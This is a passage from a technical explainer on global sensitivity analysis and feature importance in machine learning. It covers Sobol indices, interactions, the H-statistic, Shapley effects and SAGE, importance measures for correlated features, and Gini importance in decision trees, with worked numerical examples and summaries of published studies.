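| Interaction | 1/9 | 1/7 |
| Total | 7/9 | 1 |

Each input has a total index of 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7.

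The interaction is small, even though f is a pure multiplication, because the main effects capture the average slopes. The slope of f in X1 is 4·X2, which varies from 0 to 4 and averages 2. The interaction captures only the variation around that average. If both inputs instead ranged from −1/2 to 1/2, the average slope would be zero and the interaction would account for all the variance.

### What the total index does not reveal

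A positive difference Tj − Sj shows that feature j interacts with something, but not with what.

In the models X1·X2 + X3·X4 and X1·X3 + X2·X4, where all inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, every feature has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5. Only the pairwise indices distinguish the two models. For example, S12 is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.

Total indices count an interaction once for every feature in it, so they add up to 8/7 in the product model. Because of this repeated counting, dividing the sum of Tj − Sj over all features by the variance share of all interactions gives the average number of features per interaction, weighted by variance.

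In *Physics-based Prediction, uncertainty quantification and decision-making for IN718 crystallographic texture intensity*, Lu, Riris and colleagues (2026) predicted how strongly the crystals in a 3D-printed nickel alloy line up with the direction of printing. They combined a simple formula with a random forest that corrects the formula's errors, and computed Sobol indices for the correction. The inputs were four printer settings, sampled independently.

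| Printer setting | First-order index | Total index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing between laser tracks | 0.338 | 0.449 | 0.111 |
| Scan speed | 0.311 | 0.416 | 0.105 |
| Focus offset | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.103 |
| Laser power | −0.002 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Sum | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.36 |

The first-order indices sum to 0.83, so interactions account for about 17% of the variance. Dividing 0.36 by 0.17 gives about 2.1 features per interaction, which suggests that nearly all the interactions are between pairs. Laser power appears to affect the correction only through interactions, although its total index is small. The table cannot show which settings pair up. (The negative index is sampling noise, as Lu and colleagues point out.)

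### Interactions depend on the output scale

Taking the logarithm of the product model gives log f = log 4 + log X1 + log X2. This is a sum of single-feature functions, so each input has first-order and total indices of 1/2. The interaction's share of the variance falls from 1/7 to zero, even though the logarithm preserves the order of the predictions.

The same issue arises with classifiers, whose output can be a probability or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose two yes/no features are each present half the time, and the log-odds of a disease are −4 + 2·X1 + 2·X2. The features do not interact on the log-odds scale. The probability of disease is 2% with neither feature, 12% with one and 50% with both. The first feature therefore adds 10 percentage points when the second is absent and 38 when it is present, and the pairwise index on the probability scale is 0.14.

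Changing the intercept from −4 to −2 makes the probabilities 12%, 50% and 88% with neither, one or both features present. Each feature now adds 38 points whether or not the other is present, so the interaction disappears on the probability scale too. An interaction measured in probabilities can therefore depend on how common the outcome is, even if the features combine in the same way.

Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, measure interactions in classifiers on the log-odds scale. This is sensible for studying how a model combines its features, but probabilities are more relevant to a doctor who wants to know how many cases a treatment would prevent.

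Some interactions remain under any transformation of the output that preserves its order. For example, if the inputs of the product model range from −1/2 to 1/2, raising X1 raises the output when X2 is positive and lowers it when X2 is negative, and this reversal remains after any such transformation.

### Too many terms, too much noise

Computing all 2^d − 1 indices for d features is rarely practical, so analysts who go beyond first-order and total indices usually add only the indices for pairs of features. A model with 20 features has 190 such pairs.

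Measuring pairwise interactions takes few extra queries. The two-table design already includes copies of table A that each take one column from B, and the analyst adds copies of B that each take one column from A. A row of A with column j from B and the matching row of B with column k from A share only the values of features j and k, so comparing the model's outputs on such rows gives the closed index of that pair. With N rows per table and d features, computing all the first-order, pairwise and total indices takes N(2d + 2) queries.

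Precision is harder, because a pairwise index is often a small difference between large, noisy estimates. Suppose a pair has a closed index of 0.72 and first-order indices of 0.40 and 0.30, so its pairwise index is 0.02. If each of the three estimates has an independent standard error of 0.02, their difference has a standard error of about 0.035. Reducing this to 0.005 would take nearly 50 times as many queries. Estimates from shared queries have correlated errors, which can make the standard error of the difference smaller or larger. With 190 pairs and a standard error of 0.035 for each, the largest estimate would probably be close to 0.1 even if no features interacted.

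Interactions among larger groups of features are harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) with checkerboard functions, which alternate between 0 and 1 and consist of a single interaction among a chosen number of features. They estimated the terms of the decomposition at individual points, using between 100 and a million samples. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could also reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken too many samples to be practical. Too few samples also produced false effects among smaller groups of features.

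### Friedman's H-statistic

The best-known interaction measure in machine learning is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built from partial dependence. Let Fj be the average prediction as a function of feature j, and Fjk the average prediction as a function of features j and k, each shifted to have mean zero. Then

H²jk = average of [Fjk − Fj − Fk]² / average of Fjk².

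If the inputs are independent, Fj is the main effect of feature j, and Fjk is the sum of the main effects of j and k and their interaction. H²jk is therefore the pairwise Sobol index divided by the closed index of the pair. The product model has only two features, so the closed index is 1 and H² equals the Sobol index, 1/7.

The pairwise Sobol index and H² differ when other features also affect the output. Suppose we add the effect of a third, independent feature to the product model, and this effect has variance 7, nine times the variance of the original model. The pairwise Sobol index of X1 and X2 falls to 1/70, but H² remains 1/7. H² measures how far the pair's joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects, while the Sobol index measures how much the interaction contributes to the variance of the whole output. Friedman and Popescu noted that H can be high for an interaction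 with little influence on predictions. For analysts who want to ignore such interactions, they suggested replacing the denominator of H² with the variance of the full model, which gives the pairwise Sobol index when inputs are independent.

A second version of H measures the interaction between one feature and all the others. Its denominator is the variance of the prediction function, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes. With independent inputs, this version of H² equals Tj − Sj. Friedman and Popescu use it to find the features that interact, then compute the pairwise version only for those features. The same shortcut works with Sobol indices.

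Inglis and colleagues warn that, because of the denominator in the pairwise version of H, small fluctuations in the numerator can produce a falsely high value when a pair of features has almost no effect. This may explain a result in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), which computed H for boosted trees on a standard benchmark. H failed to detect the true interaction between x1 and x2 and was highest for two pairs of features that have no effect on the response. Inglis and colleagues leave out the denominator and report the square root of the average numerator, which is in the same units as the response.

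Strong main effects have the opposite influence. *REPID* (2022) proves that H depends on main effects through its denominator. For example, adding 2·X1 + 2·X2 to the product model lowers H² from 1/7 to 1/25, although the interaction's variance stays at 1/9. The pairwise Sobol index falls by the same amount in this example.

To judge whether a value of H could be due to chance, Friedman and Popescu simulate data without interactions. They fit an additive model, shuffle its errors across the rows and add them to its predictions to create new responses. They then train the full model on these responses and compute H again. Repeating this shows what values to expect when no interactions exist. They tried the method on 5,000 rows with 100 features, of which only eight mattered. They correctly attributed the interactions of x1 to a three-way interaction with x2 and x3, and found that x4 interacted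 only with x5.

This test requires retraining the model many times, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that complex models cannot always be fitted without interactions. It adds that there is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction and that H can exceed 1. With independent inputs, the exact value cannot exceed 1 because the numerator is part of the denominator, so an estimate above 1 must come from dependent features or sampling error.

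H also requires many predictions. According to Inglis and colleagues, the number for each pair of features grows with the square of the number of rows, so 1,000 rows require on the order of a million predictions per pair. The Sobol design with N = 1,000 covers all 190 pairs of twenty features with 42,000 predictions in total.

### Interaction indices from game theory

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a joint payoff among players. We can treat features as players and define a group's payoff as the variance it explains, Var(E[f(X)|Xu]), where Xu is the group's features. A group's Harsanyi dividend is the part of its payoff that no smaller group inside it can account for. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that with independent inputs, this dividend equals the variance of the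 group's interaction term in the Sobol decomposition. For a pair of features, dividing the dividend by Var(f(X)) gives the pairwise Sobol index.

Other indices also credit a pair of features with the larger interactions that contain it. The superset index, which Giles Hooker proposed in 2004, counts each of these in full. The Shapley interaction index counts half of each three-way interaction, a third of each four-way interaction, and so on.

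Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate different ways of counting interactions with the function X1 + X2 + X3 + X1·X2 + X1·X2·X3, whose inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the five terms contributes a fifth of the variance, which gives these values:

| Pair | Pairwise Sobol index | Shapley interaction index | Superset index | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
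| X1, X3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| X2, X3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Pairwise Sobol indices and H² do not show that X3 interacts with other features. The superset index does, but it does not separate a three-way interaction from pairwise ones.

Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar pattern in a boosted-tree model of California house prices. Median income had almost no main effect but took part in strong higher-order interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude. The pairwise interaction value for latitude and longitude was negative, which they interpreted as redundancy. A variance share cannot be negative when inputs are independent, so these values are not ordinary Sobol indices.

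Many explanation tools use game theory to explain individual predictions instead of variance. In these tools, a feature's Shapley value is its share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Bordt and von Luxburg show that this value equals the feature's main effect at that point plus an equal share of each interaction involving the feature. In the product model, the prediction at X1 = 1 and X2 = 0 is 0, one below the mean. The main effects there are 1 for X1 and −1 for X2, and the interaction is −1, so X1 gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and X2 gets −1 − 0.5 = −1.5.

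The value of 0.5 does not show whether an interaction was involved, because a main effect of 0.5 alone would give the same result. Interactions can also cancel out. In the function X1·X2 − X1·X3, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, X1 has a Shapley value of 0 when all three inputs equal 1. Its total Sobol index is 1, because variances are never negative and so cannot cancel.

Bordt and von Luxburg introduce n-Shapley values, which show interactions separately by scoring every group of up to n features. With n = 1 these are ordinary Shapley values, and with n equal to the number of features they are the full decomposition of the prediction. If the model contains no interaction among more than n features, the scores recover the model's terms exactly.

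Bordt and von Luxburg also used the full decomposition to compare four kinds of classifier on four datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, had very high degrees of interaction but tended to be less accurate than a model with no interactions. Strong interactions in a fitted model are therefore weak evidence of interactions in the real world.

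### Interactions in a model of halo gas

Sorini, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning of Halo Gas Density Profiles*, used first-order and total indices to study the gas in and around galaxies. They trained random forests on three sets of cosmological simulations to predict gas density at different distances from the centre of a halo, the much larger concentration of mostly dark matter in which each galaxy sits. The six features were the halo's total mass and five properties of its central galaxy: gas mass, stellar mass, star formation rate, and the mass and growth rate of its black hole. Average accuracy was about 83–90%, where 90% means that predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.26.

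Sorini and colleagues computed separate indices for each distance, using tables of 16,384 rows. By the formula above, six features require 229,376 queries. They took an index seriously only if the variation due to the feature was at least as large as the forest's typical error.

The gas mass of the central galaxy was the most important feature in nearly every case. Its first-order and total indices were usually about equal, so little of its effect came from interactions with other features. Halo mass generally came second, and its total index was always noticeably higher than its first-order index. The black hole's growth rate had no significant effect in any simulation.

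Pairwise indices were typically 10 to 100 times smaller than first-order ones, so Sorini and colleagues ignored interactions among three or more features. This is risky because a three-way product such as X1·X2·X3 can have pairwise indices of zero. Ignoring these interactions doesn't affect the total indices, because the column-swapping design includes interactions of every size without estimating each one.

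They attribute the difference between halo mass's two indices to its strong correlations with other galaxy properties. However, they sampled every feature independently, so the difference measures only interactions in the forest's prediction function. Correlations in the training data could still have affected the difference indirectly, by leaving large regions of the feature space without examples. The sampled ranges include impossible cases, such as a halo less massive than the gas in its central galaxy. Mase and colleagues warn that predictions for such inputs are unreliable and may be meaningless, so some of the measured interaction could come from how the forest extrapolates.

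The forests also predict the logarithm of density. A feature that multiplies density by the same factor in every halo has a purely additive effect on the logarithm, but would interact with other features if the forests predicted density itself. The finding that gas mass acts mostly alone therefore applies to relative changes in density and might not hold for absolute changes.

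## What happens to the indices when features are correlated?

The definitions and estimates so far have assumed independent inputs, but the columns of a data table usually depend on one another.

We can still calculate first-order and total indices when features are correlated, because the formulas contain only averages and variances. But the results are no longer shares of a common total, and researchers have proposed more than half a dozen replacements. Researchers disagree partly about the mathematics and partly about whether a feature that repeats another's information should count as important.

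### Why the shares stop adding up

Let m = X1 + X2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Suppose the response has no noise and the fitted model has learned m exactly. The output variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8.

Knowing X1 also tells us about X2, whose average is then 0.9·X1. The average output given X1 is 1.9·X1, which has variance 3.61, so the first-order index of X1 is 3.61/3.8 = 0.95. If we know X2 instead, X1 still varies around 0.9·X2 with variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the total index of X1 is 0.19/3.8 = 0.05. By symmetry, X2 has the same two values.

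Each feature's total index is 19 times smaller than its first-order index, whereas with independent features it is never smaller. The first-order indices add up to 1.9 and the total indices to 0.1. With independent features, the first-order sum is at most 1 and the total sum is at least 1.

The cause lies in the decomposition. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, work out its terms for a linear function of two correlated normal features. In our example they are

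f1 = 1.9·X1, f2 = 1.9·X2, f12 = −0.9·X1 − 0.9·X2.

The terms still sum to m, but their variances (3.61, 3.61 and 3.08) add up to 10.3, while the variance of m is 3.8. The terms are correlated, so the variance of their sum also includes their covariances, which contribute −6.5 here.

The term f12 removes the overlap included in both f1 and f2. It does not show an interaction, since m is additive. The pairwise index is 1 − 0.95 − 0.95 = −0.9, but a share of variance cannot be negative.

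A negative correlation produces the opposite error. If the correlation is −0.9, the output variance is 0.2, each first-order index is 0.05 and each total index is 0.95. For independent inputs, a gap of 0.90 would mean that interactions cause most of the variance, but this function has none. The difference Tj − Sj no longer measures interactions once features are correlated.

### What the two indices still mean

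The first-order index is still the share of variance we expect to remove by learning a feature, because the law of total variance doesn't require independence. In our example, learning X1 would remove 95% of the variance. The total index is still the share of variance left when every other feature is known, so it is low for X1, which adds little once X2 is known.

When features are correlated, a small total index no longer means we can safely freeze a feature. With independent inputs, freezing a feature at a random value causes an average error of twice its total index. In our example, freezing X1 at z while X2 varies as before gives an error of (1 + z²)/3.8. This error is at least 0.26 and averages 0.53 over random z, more than ten times the total index of 0.05. Retraining without X1 works much better, because the new model can predict 1.9·X2 and lose only 5% of the variance.

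Total indices can also mislead when we drop several features at once. If X1 and X2 are identical, each has a total index of zero because the other can replace it, but dropping both removes the information they share. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, note that a total index of zero means only that the output can be written as a function of the remaining features. If such a feature has a positive first-order index, it must be correlated with them.

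If an analyst ignores the correlation and fills the two tables of the column-swapping design with independent draws, both features will have first-order and total indices of 0.5, but those values describe a population in which X1 and X2 are unrelated.

### Conditional and marginal versions

One response to correlation is to keep the original formulas but calculate more indices. In 2012, Sergei Kucherenko and colleagues estimated both indices by sampling from conditional distributions, while Thierry Mara and Stefano Tarantola first converted the features into independent variables. Iooss and Prieur describe a later version that gives each feature four indices.

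One method for correlated features transforms them in sequence. The first feature stays as it is, and each later one keeps only the part that the earlier ones do not predict. A feature's indices are called full when it is placed first, because they include everything it shares with the others, and independent when it is placed last, because they include only what the others cannot predict.

With X1 first, m = 1.9·X1 + R, where R is the part of X2 that X1 does not predict, and the full first-order and full total indices of X1 are both 0.95. With X1 last, its independent first-order and independent total indices are both 0.05. The ordinary total index is smaller than the ordinary first-order index because the ordinary first-order index is the full one, while the ordinary total index is the independent one. Within each pair, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, as usual,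 and their equality correctly suggests that X1 takes part in no interaction.

This method needs the conditional distributions and a separate ordering for each feature. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, point out that those distributions are hard to estimate from a limited sample.

Bénard and colleagues define a different quantity, the marginal total index, which treats feature j as if it were independent of all the others:

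marginal total index = E[Var(m(X′j, X-j)|X-j)] / Var(Y),

where X′j is a fresh draw from the overall distribution of feature j. The other features keep their correlations with one another. In our example, X′1 has variance 1 whatever the value of X2, so the index is 1/3.8 = 0.26 for each feature. This is also the smallest error we can get by freezing X1.

For an additive function, correlation affects only the denominator of the marginal total index, which can give odd results. With a correlation of −0.9, the two features largely cancel out, so the output variance is 0.2 and each feature has an index of 5.

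The marginal total index equals the ordinary total index when features are independent. Bénard and colleagues also prove that one index is zero exactly when the other is, but they assume that every combination of feature values can occur, so the proof does not cover identical features, whose ordinary total index is zero but whose marginal index may not be. The marginal index also shares a problem with permutation importance: it depends on the model's output for combinations that may never occur in the data.

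### A decomposition for dependent inputs

Another approach is to modify the decomposition itself, as Gaëlle Chastaing, Fabrice Gamboa and Clémentine Prieur did in 2012, building on work by Charles Stone and Giles Hooker. They require each term to be uncorrelated with the terms for smaller subsets of its features. For example, f12 must be uncorrelated with f1 and f2, but f1 and f2 may be correlated with each other. A feature's index then combines the variance of its term with the covariances between that term and others.

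In our example, we can take f1 = X1, f2 = X2 and f12 = 0. Each feature's share is its own variance of 1 plus the covariance of 0.9, which gives 1.9, half of the output variance of 3.8.

Owen and Prieur raise two objections. The first concerns the theorem's condition that the joint density be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups of features were independent. Correlated normal features violate this condition, so the theorem does not cover our example, even though a suitable decomposition is easy to find. The condition also excludes data in which some combinations of feature values are impossible, such as when X1 can never exceed X2.

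The other objection is that the indices can be negative. Suppose X2 has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, and the correlation is −0.9. The output variance is 1 + 9 − 5.4 = 4.6. X1 gets (1 − 2.7)/4.6 = −0.37 and X2 gets 1.37. The negative value is informative, because X1 offsets some of the variation in X2, and holding X1 constant would raise the output variance from 4.6 to 9. But the indices make little sense as a ranking, because a feature that the function ignores would score zero and rank above X1.

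### Shapley effects

Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1. Art Owen proposed them in 2014 for independent inputs, and Eunhye Song, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum recommended them for dependent inputs in 2016.

To calculate Shapley effects, we add the features one at a time and record how much each addition raises the closed index. A feature's Shapley effect is its average contribution over all possible orders. In our example, X1 contributes 0.95 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 0.5, and so is X2's. In the example with the negative index, the Shapley effects are 0.33 for X1 and 0.67 for X2.

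The contributions cannot be negative because adding a feature never reduces the variance that a group explains. They sum to 1 because the explained share of the variance rises from 0 to 1 in each order of adding features. With independent inputs, the features in an interaction share its variance equally, as they share interactions in Shapley values for single predictions, so the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total indices.

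When features are correlated, a feature's Shapley effect does not always lie between its first-order and total Sobol indices. Iooss and Prieur study X1 + X2·X3, the function from our first worked example, with a correlation between X1 and X3. If that correlation is 0.7 and all three features have variance 1, X3 has a first-order index of 0.245 and a total index of 0.255, but its Shapley effect is 0.29. The Shapley effect reflects both the information X3 shares with X1 and its interaction with X2, while each Sobol index leaves out part of one or the other.

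Owen and Prieur show that two features that determine each other always have equal Shapley effects. In the function 1,000,000·X1 + X2, where X1 is always a million times X2, X1 has a far larger coefficient and variance. But either feature is enough to calculate the output, so each gets half of the output's variance.

Shapley effects also work when some combinations of feature values are impossible. Owen and Prieur give the example of predicting a sea turtle's weight from whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs. No turtle is both, but column swapping would create rows for male turtles carrying eggs. The Shapley calculation needs only average weights among turtles that exist.

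The main drawback is the amount of computation, because each of the 2^d − 1 groups of features requires its own conditional averages. Song and colleagues reduced the work by randomly sampling orderings of the features.

To estimate Shapley effects for slow simulations, Iooss and Prieur replaced the simulator with a Gaussian process. They tested this on a version of the Ishigami function with two correlated inputs. A Gaussian process trained on 200 runs of the function explained 98% of the variance and gave satisfactory estimates. With 50 runs it explained 78%, and the estimates were much less precise.

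### SAGE, a version based on prediction error

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, applies the same averaging to prediction error. Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2020. The value of a group of features is the reduction in average loss when we predict from those features instead of always predicting the mean:

v(u) = E[loss(Y, E[Y])] − E[loss(Y, E[Y|Xu])].

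With squared error, this reduction equals Var(E[Y|Xu]), so SAGE is the Shapley effect before division by the variance of Y. Both features in our example score 1.9. With other losses, the method also works for classifiers. With cross-entropy, v(u) is the amount of information the features in the group carry about the class.

This definition requires the average prediction given each group of known features. Covert and colleagues also offer a version that saves work by filling in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Researchers call the original conditional SAGE and the shortcut marginal SAGE. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) stress that the two versions measure different quantities, so the shortcut is not just a quicker estimate of the original. Both give 1.9 in our example, but they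 differ for features that the model does not use.

### Credit for a feature that does nothing

Suppose m = X1, and X2 is a null feature that has a correlation of 0.6 with X1. X2 explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance by itself, but nothing more once X1 is known. It therefore contributes 0.36 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.18. X1 gets the remaining 0.82.

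Reyero Lobo and colleagues reproduced this pattern with boosted trees trained on 10,000 rows. Conditional SAGE gave the null feature, X2, a clearly positive score. In theory, marginal SAGE gives it zero, because changing X2 never changes the output of m.

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call this behaviour "Shapley's joke". They object that it defeats factor fixing, since an analyst cannot tell from a positive Shapley effect whether the model needs the feature. Their proportional marginal effects also divide the whole variance into nonnegative shares, but this method weights the possible feature orders unequally so that a null feature gets nothing. With two features, the shares are proportional to the total indices. Both features still get 0.5 in the example with correlation 0.9, while for m = X1, X1 gets 1 and the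 other feature gets 0.

Proportional marginal effects also separate strong features from weak ones more sharply than Shapley effects do. For m = X1 + 2·X2 with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley effects are 0.47 and 0.53, while the proportional marginal effects are 0.2 and 0.8. The proportional marginal effects keep these values however close the correlation comes to 1, which can make them fragile. At a correlation of 0.99, X1 + 2·X2 and 2·X1 + X2 give almost the same predictions, and training could easily produce either, but the two features' shares would be reversed.

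### Removing the effect of correlation

Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman start from the opposite complaint, that the total index understates the importance of correlated features. They call this correlation distortion. As Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain, one of their remedies divides the numerator of the total index by the variance of feature j that the other features leave unexplained:

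decorrelated index = E[Var(m(X)|X-j)] / E[(Xj − E[Xj|X-j])²].

In our example this is 0.19/0.19 = 1 for each feature. For any linear function, the index equals the squared coefficient, which Verdinelli and Wasserman require of a good measure. They also want a feature's importance to stay the same if we make that feature independent of the others.

The ratio does not always meet this second requirement. For m = X1² with normal features of variance 1, it equals 2(1 + r²), where r is the correlation between X1 and X2, so it rises from 2 at r = 0 to 3.62 at r = 0.9. The marginal total index before division by Var(Y) does meet the requirement, because it treats the feature as independent from the start.

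The decorrelated index depends on the feature's units and is not a share of variance. When one feature is almost a copy of another, the index is a ratio of two numbers close to zero, so small estimation errors can change it greatly.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, take a different route in three steps:

1. They map the original features to new, independent ones, using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.
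2. They compute the unnormalised total index of each new feature.
3. They pass this importance back to the original features, according to how strongly each original feature changes when a new one changes.

For a linear function of normal features, the scores sum to the output variance. Both features in our example score 1.9. When m = X1 and the two features have correlation 0.6, X1 scores 0.82 and X2 scores 0.18, the same as their Shapley effects.

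The method is much faster than computing Shapley effects because it doesn't evaluate every group of features. It also provides confidence intervals, although the theory behind them doesn't hold when the true importance is zero. Du and colleagues applied it to 611 samples of HIV with 832 features to find what makes the virus resistant to an antibody. Many of these features describe overlapping parts of the virus's outer envelope. They found 30 features with significant importance, and the highest-scoring groups were related to the antibody's binding site and to nearby sugar molecules.

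The scores depend on the chosen map, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, and the choice can matter a lot when features are identical. If X1 = X2 and m = X1 + X2, the output variance is 4, and the map that gave 1.9 above would give each copy a score of 2. In their own example with identical features, Du and colleagues instead use a map in which one new feature carries all the shared information, and each copy then scores 4.

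The table collects the values for the two examples, all divided by the output variance.

| Measure | m = X1 + X2, correlation 0.9: each feature | m = X1, correlation 0.6: X1 | m = X1, correlation 0.6: X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Total index | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Marginal total index | 0.26 | 1 | 0 |
| Dependent-input decomposition | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
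| Proportional marginal effect | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Decorrelated index | 0.26 | 1 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

### Should a redundant feature lose importance?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that an importance measure should be zero exactly when a feature adds no information about the response beyond what the other features provide. Otherwise, scientists looking for the causes of a disease, for example, will follow up features that matter only because they are correlated with something else. They add that Shapley values give nearly every feature some importance, so the list of important features is too long to be useful.

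They therefore criticise disentangled importance, which satisfies their rule for the new, independent features but not for the original ones. They warn that it can produce many false discoveries. In one simulation by Du and colleagues, the response was 5·X1 plus noise, and X2 had a correlation of 0.8 with X1. Disentangled importance gave X2 a positive score, which is a false discovery if the aim is to find the features that m uses. Du and colleagues count this score as a success because X2 carries information about the response. They say that their scores should not be used to select features, and that a high score does not make a feature indispensable.

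The objection to the total index is that it can understate the importance of features that m does use. In the same simulation, the total index of X1 falls to 0.36 of the explainable variance, even though m depends only on X1. When two features are identical, the total index falls to zero for both, and Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that users will conclude that neither matters.

Mase and colleagues go further and defend giving credit to features that a model does not use. They study COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Race is not an input, but the program may treat Black defendants differently through features correlated with race. A measure that gives every unused feature zero could not detect this. Their method, cohort Shapley, works from the predictions alone. It compares a defendant with groups of real defendants who are similar in one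 or more features, so it never needs an impossible combination of feature values.

This is a good reason to measure the association between race and the predictions, but a weaker reason to use Shapley effects to do it. If m = X1 and X2 stands for race, the first-order index shows directly that race explains 36% of the variation in predictions. The Shapley effect is half that, 0.18, because it also averages in the case where we already know X1 and race adds nothing. Verdinelli and Wasserman similarly object that the size of a Shapley value does not correspond to anything tangible.

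Shapley effects also depend on how many versions of a feature the table contains. Suppose m = X1 + X2, with independent features of equal variance, so that each has a Shapley effect of 0.5. Adding an exact copy of X1 to the table leaves the response unchanged, but X1 and its copy then get 0.25 each, so X2 ranks first.

People who disagree about whether to discount correlated features are often answering different questions. In Reyero Lobo and colleagues' house-price example, floor area and number of rooms carry much of the same information, while the neighbourhood adds something new. Discounting floor area and number of rooms makes sense for someone who wants to know what each feature contributes uniquely, but not for someone who wants to know which features are useful predictors.

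Bénard and colleagues similarly distinguish finding a small set of features that predicts well from listing every influential feature for experts to examine. If two influential features are strongly correlated, the small set should contain only one of them, but the full list should include both, since they may be different physical quantities. Bénard and colleagues recommend the total index for choosing the small set and consider Shapley effects well suited to the full list.

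Proportional marginal effects and the marginal total index, however, give null features a score of zero without reducing two equally useful, correlated features to almost nothing. An analyst who wants the experts' list to keep redundant features but exclude those that m does not use could therefore choose either of them over Shapley effects.

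## What does Gini importance measure?

Gini importance adds up the improvements from the splits in decision trees, so unlike Sobol indices and Shapley effects, it applies only to models made of such trees, such as random forests. Software can record these improvements during training, so the score takes almost no extra computation, and it is one of the most widely used importance measures for forests. But Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, complained that "we do not even know what this indicator estimates". He then proved that in the simplest case it estimates the variance of a feature's own term in the Sobol decomposition.

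### Splits and impurity

A decision tree sorts rows of data with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a house is larger than 90 square metres. Each question splits a group of rows, called a node, into two smaller nodes. Nodes that are not split further are called leaves. To predict the response for a new case, we follow the questions down to a leaf and take the average response of the training rows there, or their most common class.

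At each node, the training algorithm tries every available feature and cut point and keeps the split that reduces impurity the most. In regression, impurity is the variance of the responses in the node. In classification it is usually Gini impurity, the probability that two rows drawn at random from the node, with replacement, belong to different classes. The reduction is

impurity of the node − (share of its rows going left × impurity on the left) − (share going right × impurity on the right).

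A feature's Gini importance is the sum of the impurity reductions from all splits on that feature, each weighted by the fraction of all rows that reach the node. A random forest averages this sum over many trees. Each tree grows on a random sample of the rows, and each split considers only a random subset of the features.

Suppose a tree predicts which of 100 borrowers default. It first splits on income, then splits the low-income group on age.

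| Node | Rows | Defaults | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| High income | 50 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Low income | 50 | 40 | 0.32 |
| Low income, younger | 25 | 25 | 0.00 |
| Low income, older | 25 | 15 | 0.48 |

The income split lowers the impurity from 0.50 to an average of 0.32, so income has an importance of 0.18. The age split lowers the impurity at its node from 0.32 to an average of 0.24, but only half the rows reach that node, so age has an importance of 0.04.

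### Gini impurity as a variance

If a yes-or-no response is coded as 1 or 0 and a share p of the rows in a node are ones, the variance of the response is p(1 − p). Gini impurity is the probability that two random draws from the node differ, which is 2p(1 − p). It is therefore twice the variance in every node, so both criteria give the same splits.

*Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* uses this relation to connect Gini importance with the total index. The total index is a ratio of two variances, and replacing both with Gini impurities doesn't change it. If the features determine the class exactly, the total index is therefore the expected rise in impurity from dropping feature j, divided by the initial impurity.

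Gini importance still differs from the total index, which conditions on the exact values of all the other features. In a tree, a split on feature j comes after only a few splits on some of the other features, and the order of these splits varies between trees. Much of the behaviour of Gini importance follows from this dependence on order.

### What the importances add up to

In the loan example, the two importances sum to 0.22, and the average impurity left in the leaves is 0.28. Together they make up the original 0.50. This works for any tree, because each split takes its reduction from the impurity that earlier splits left behind. For regression, Scornet writes the result as

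Var(Y) = sum of the Gini importances + mean squared error of the tree,

with everything calculated on the rows that grew the tree. Dividing the sum of the importances by Var(Y) gives R², the share of variance that the tree explains.

We can say more about the individual importances if the features are independent and the regression function m is additive, so that m = m1(X1) + ... + md(Xd) plus a constant. A split on X1 then leaves the variance of the other terms unchanged in both child nodes, so the entire reduction in variance comes from m1. As the splits continue, m1 varies less within each leaf, until the splits on X1 have removed all of Var(m1(X1)). Scornet proves that the importance of each feature converges to the variance of its own term as the data grow, if the tree is deep enough and its leaves still contain many rows. The proof covers regression with uniformly distributed features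 and normally distributed noise.

For example, if m = X1 and X1 is uniform between 0 and 1, the first cut, at 1/2, reduces the variance by 1/16. The two cuts at the next level reduce it by another 1/64 in total, the four after that by 1/256, and so on. The total reduction converges to 1/12, the variance of X1.

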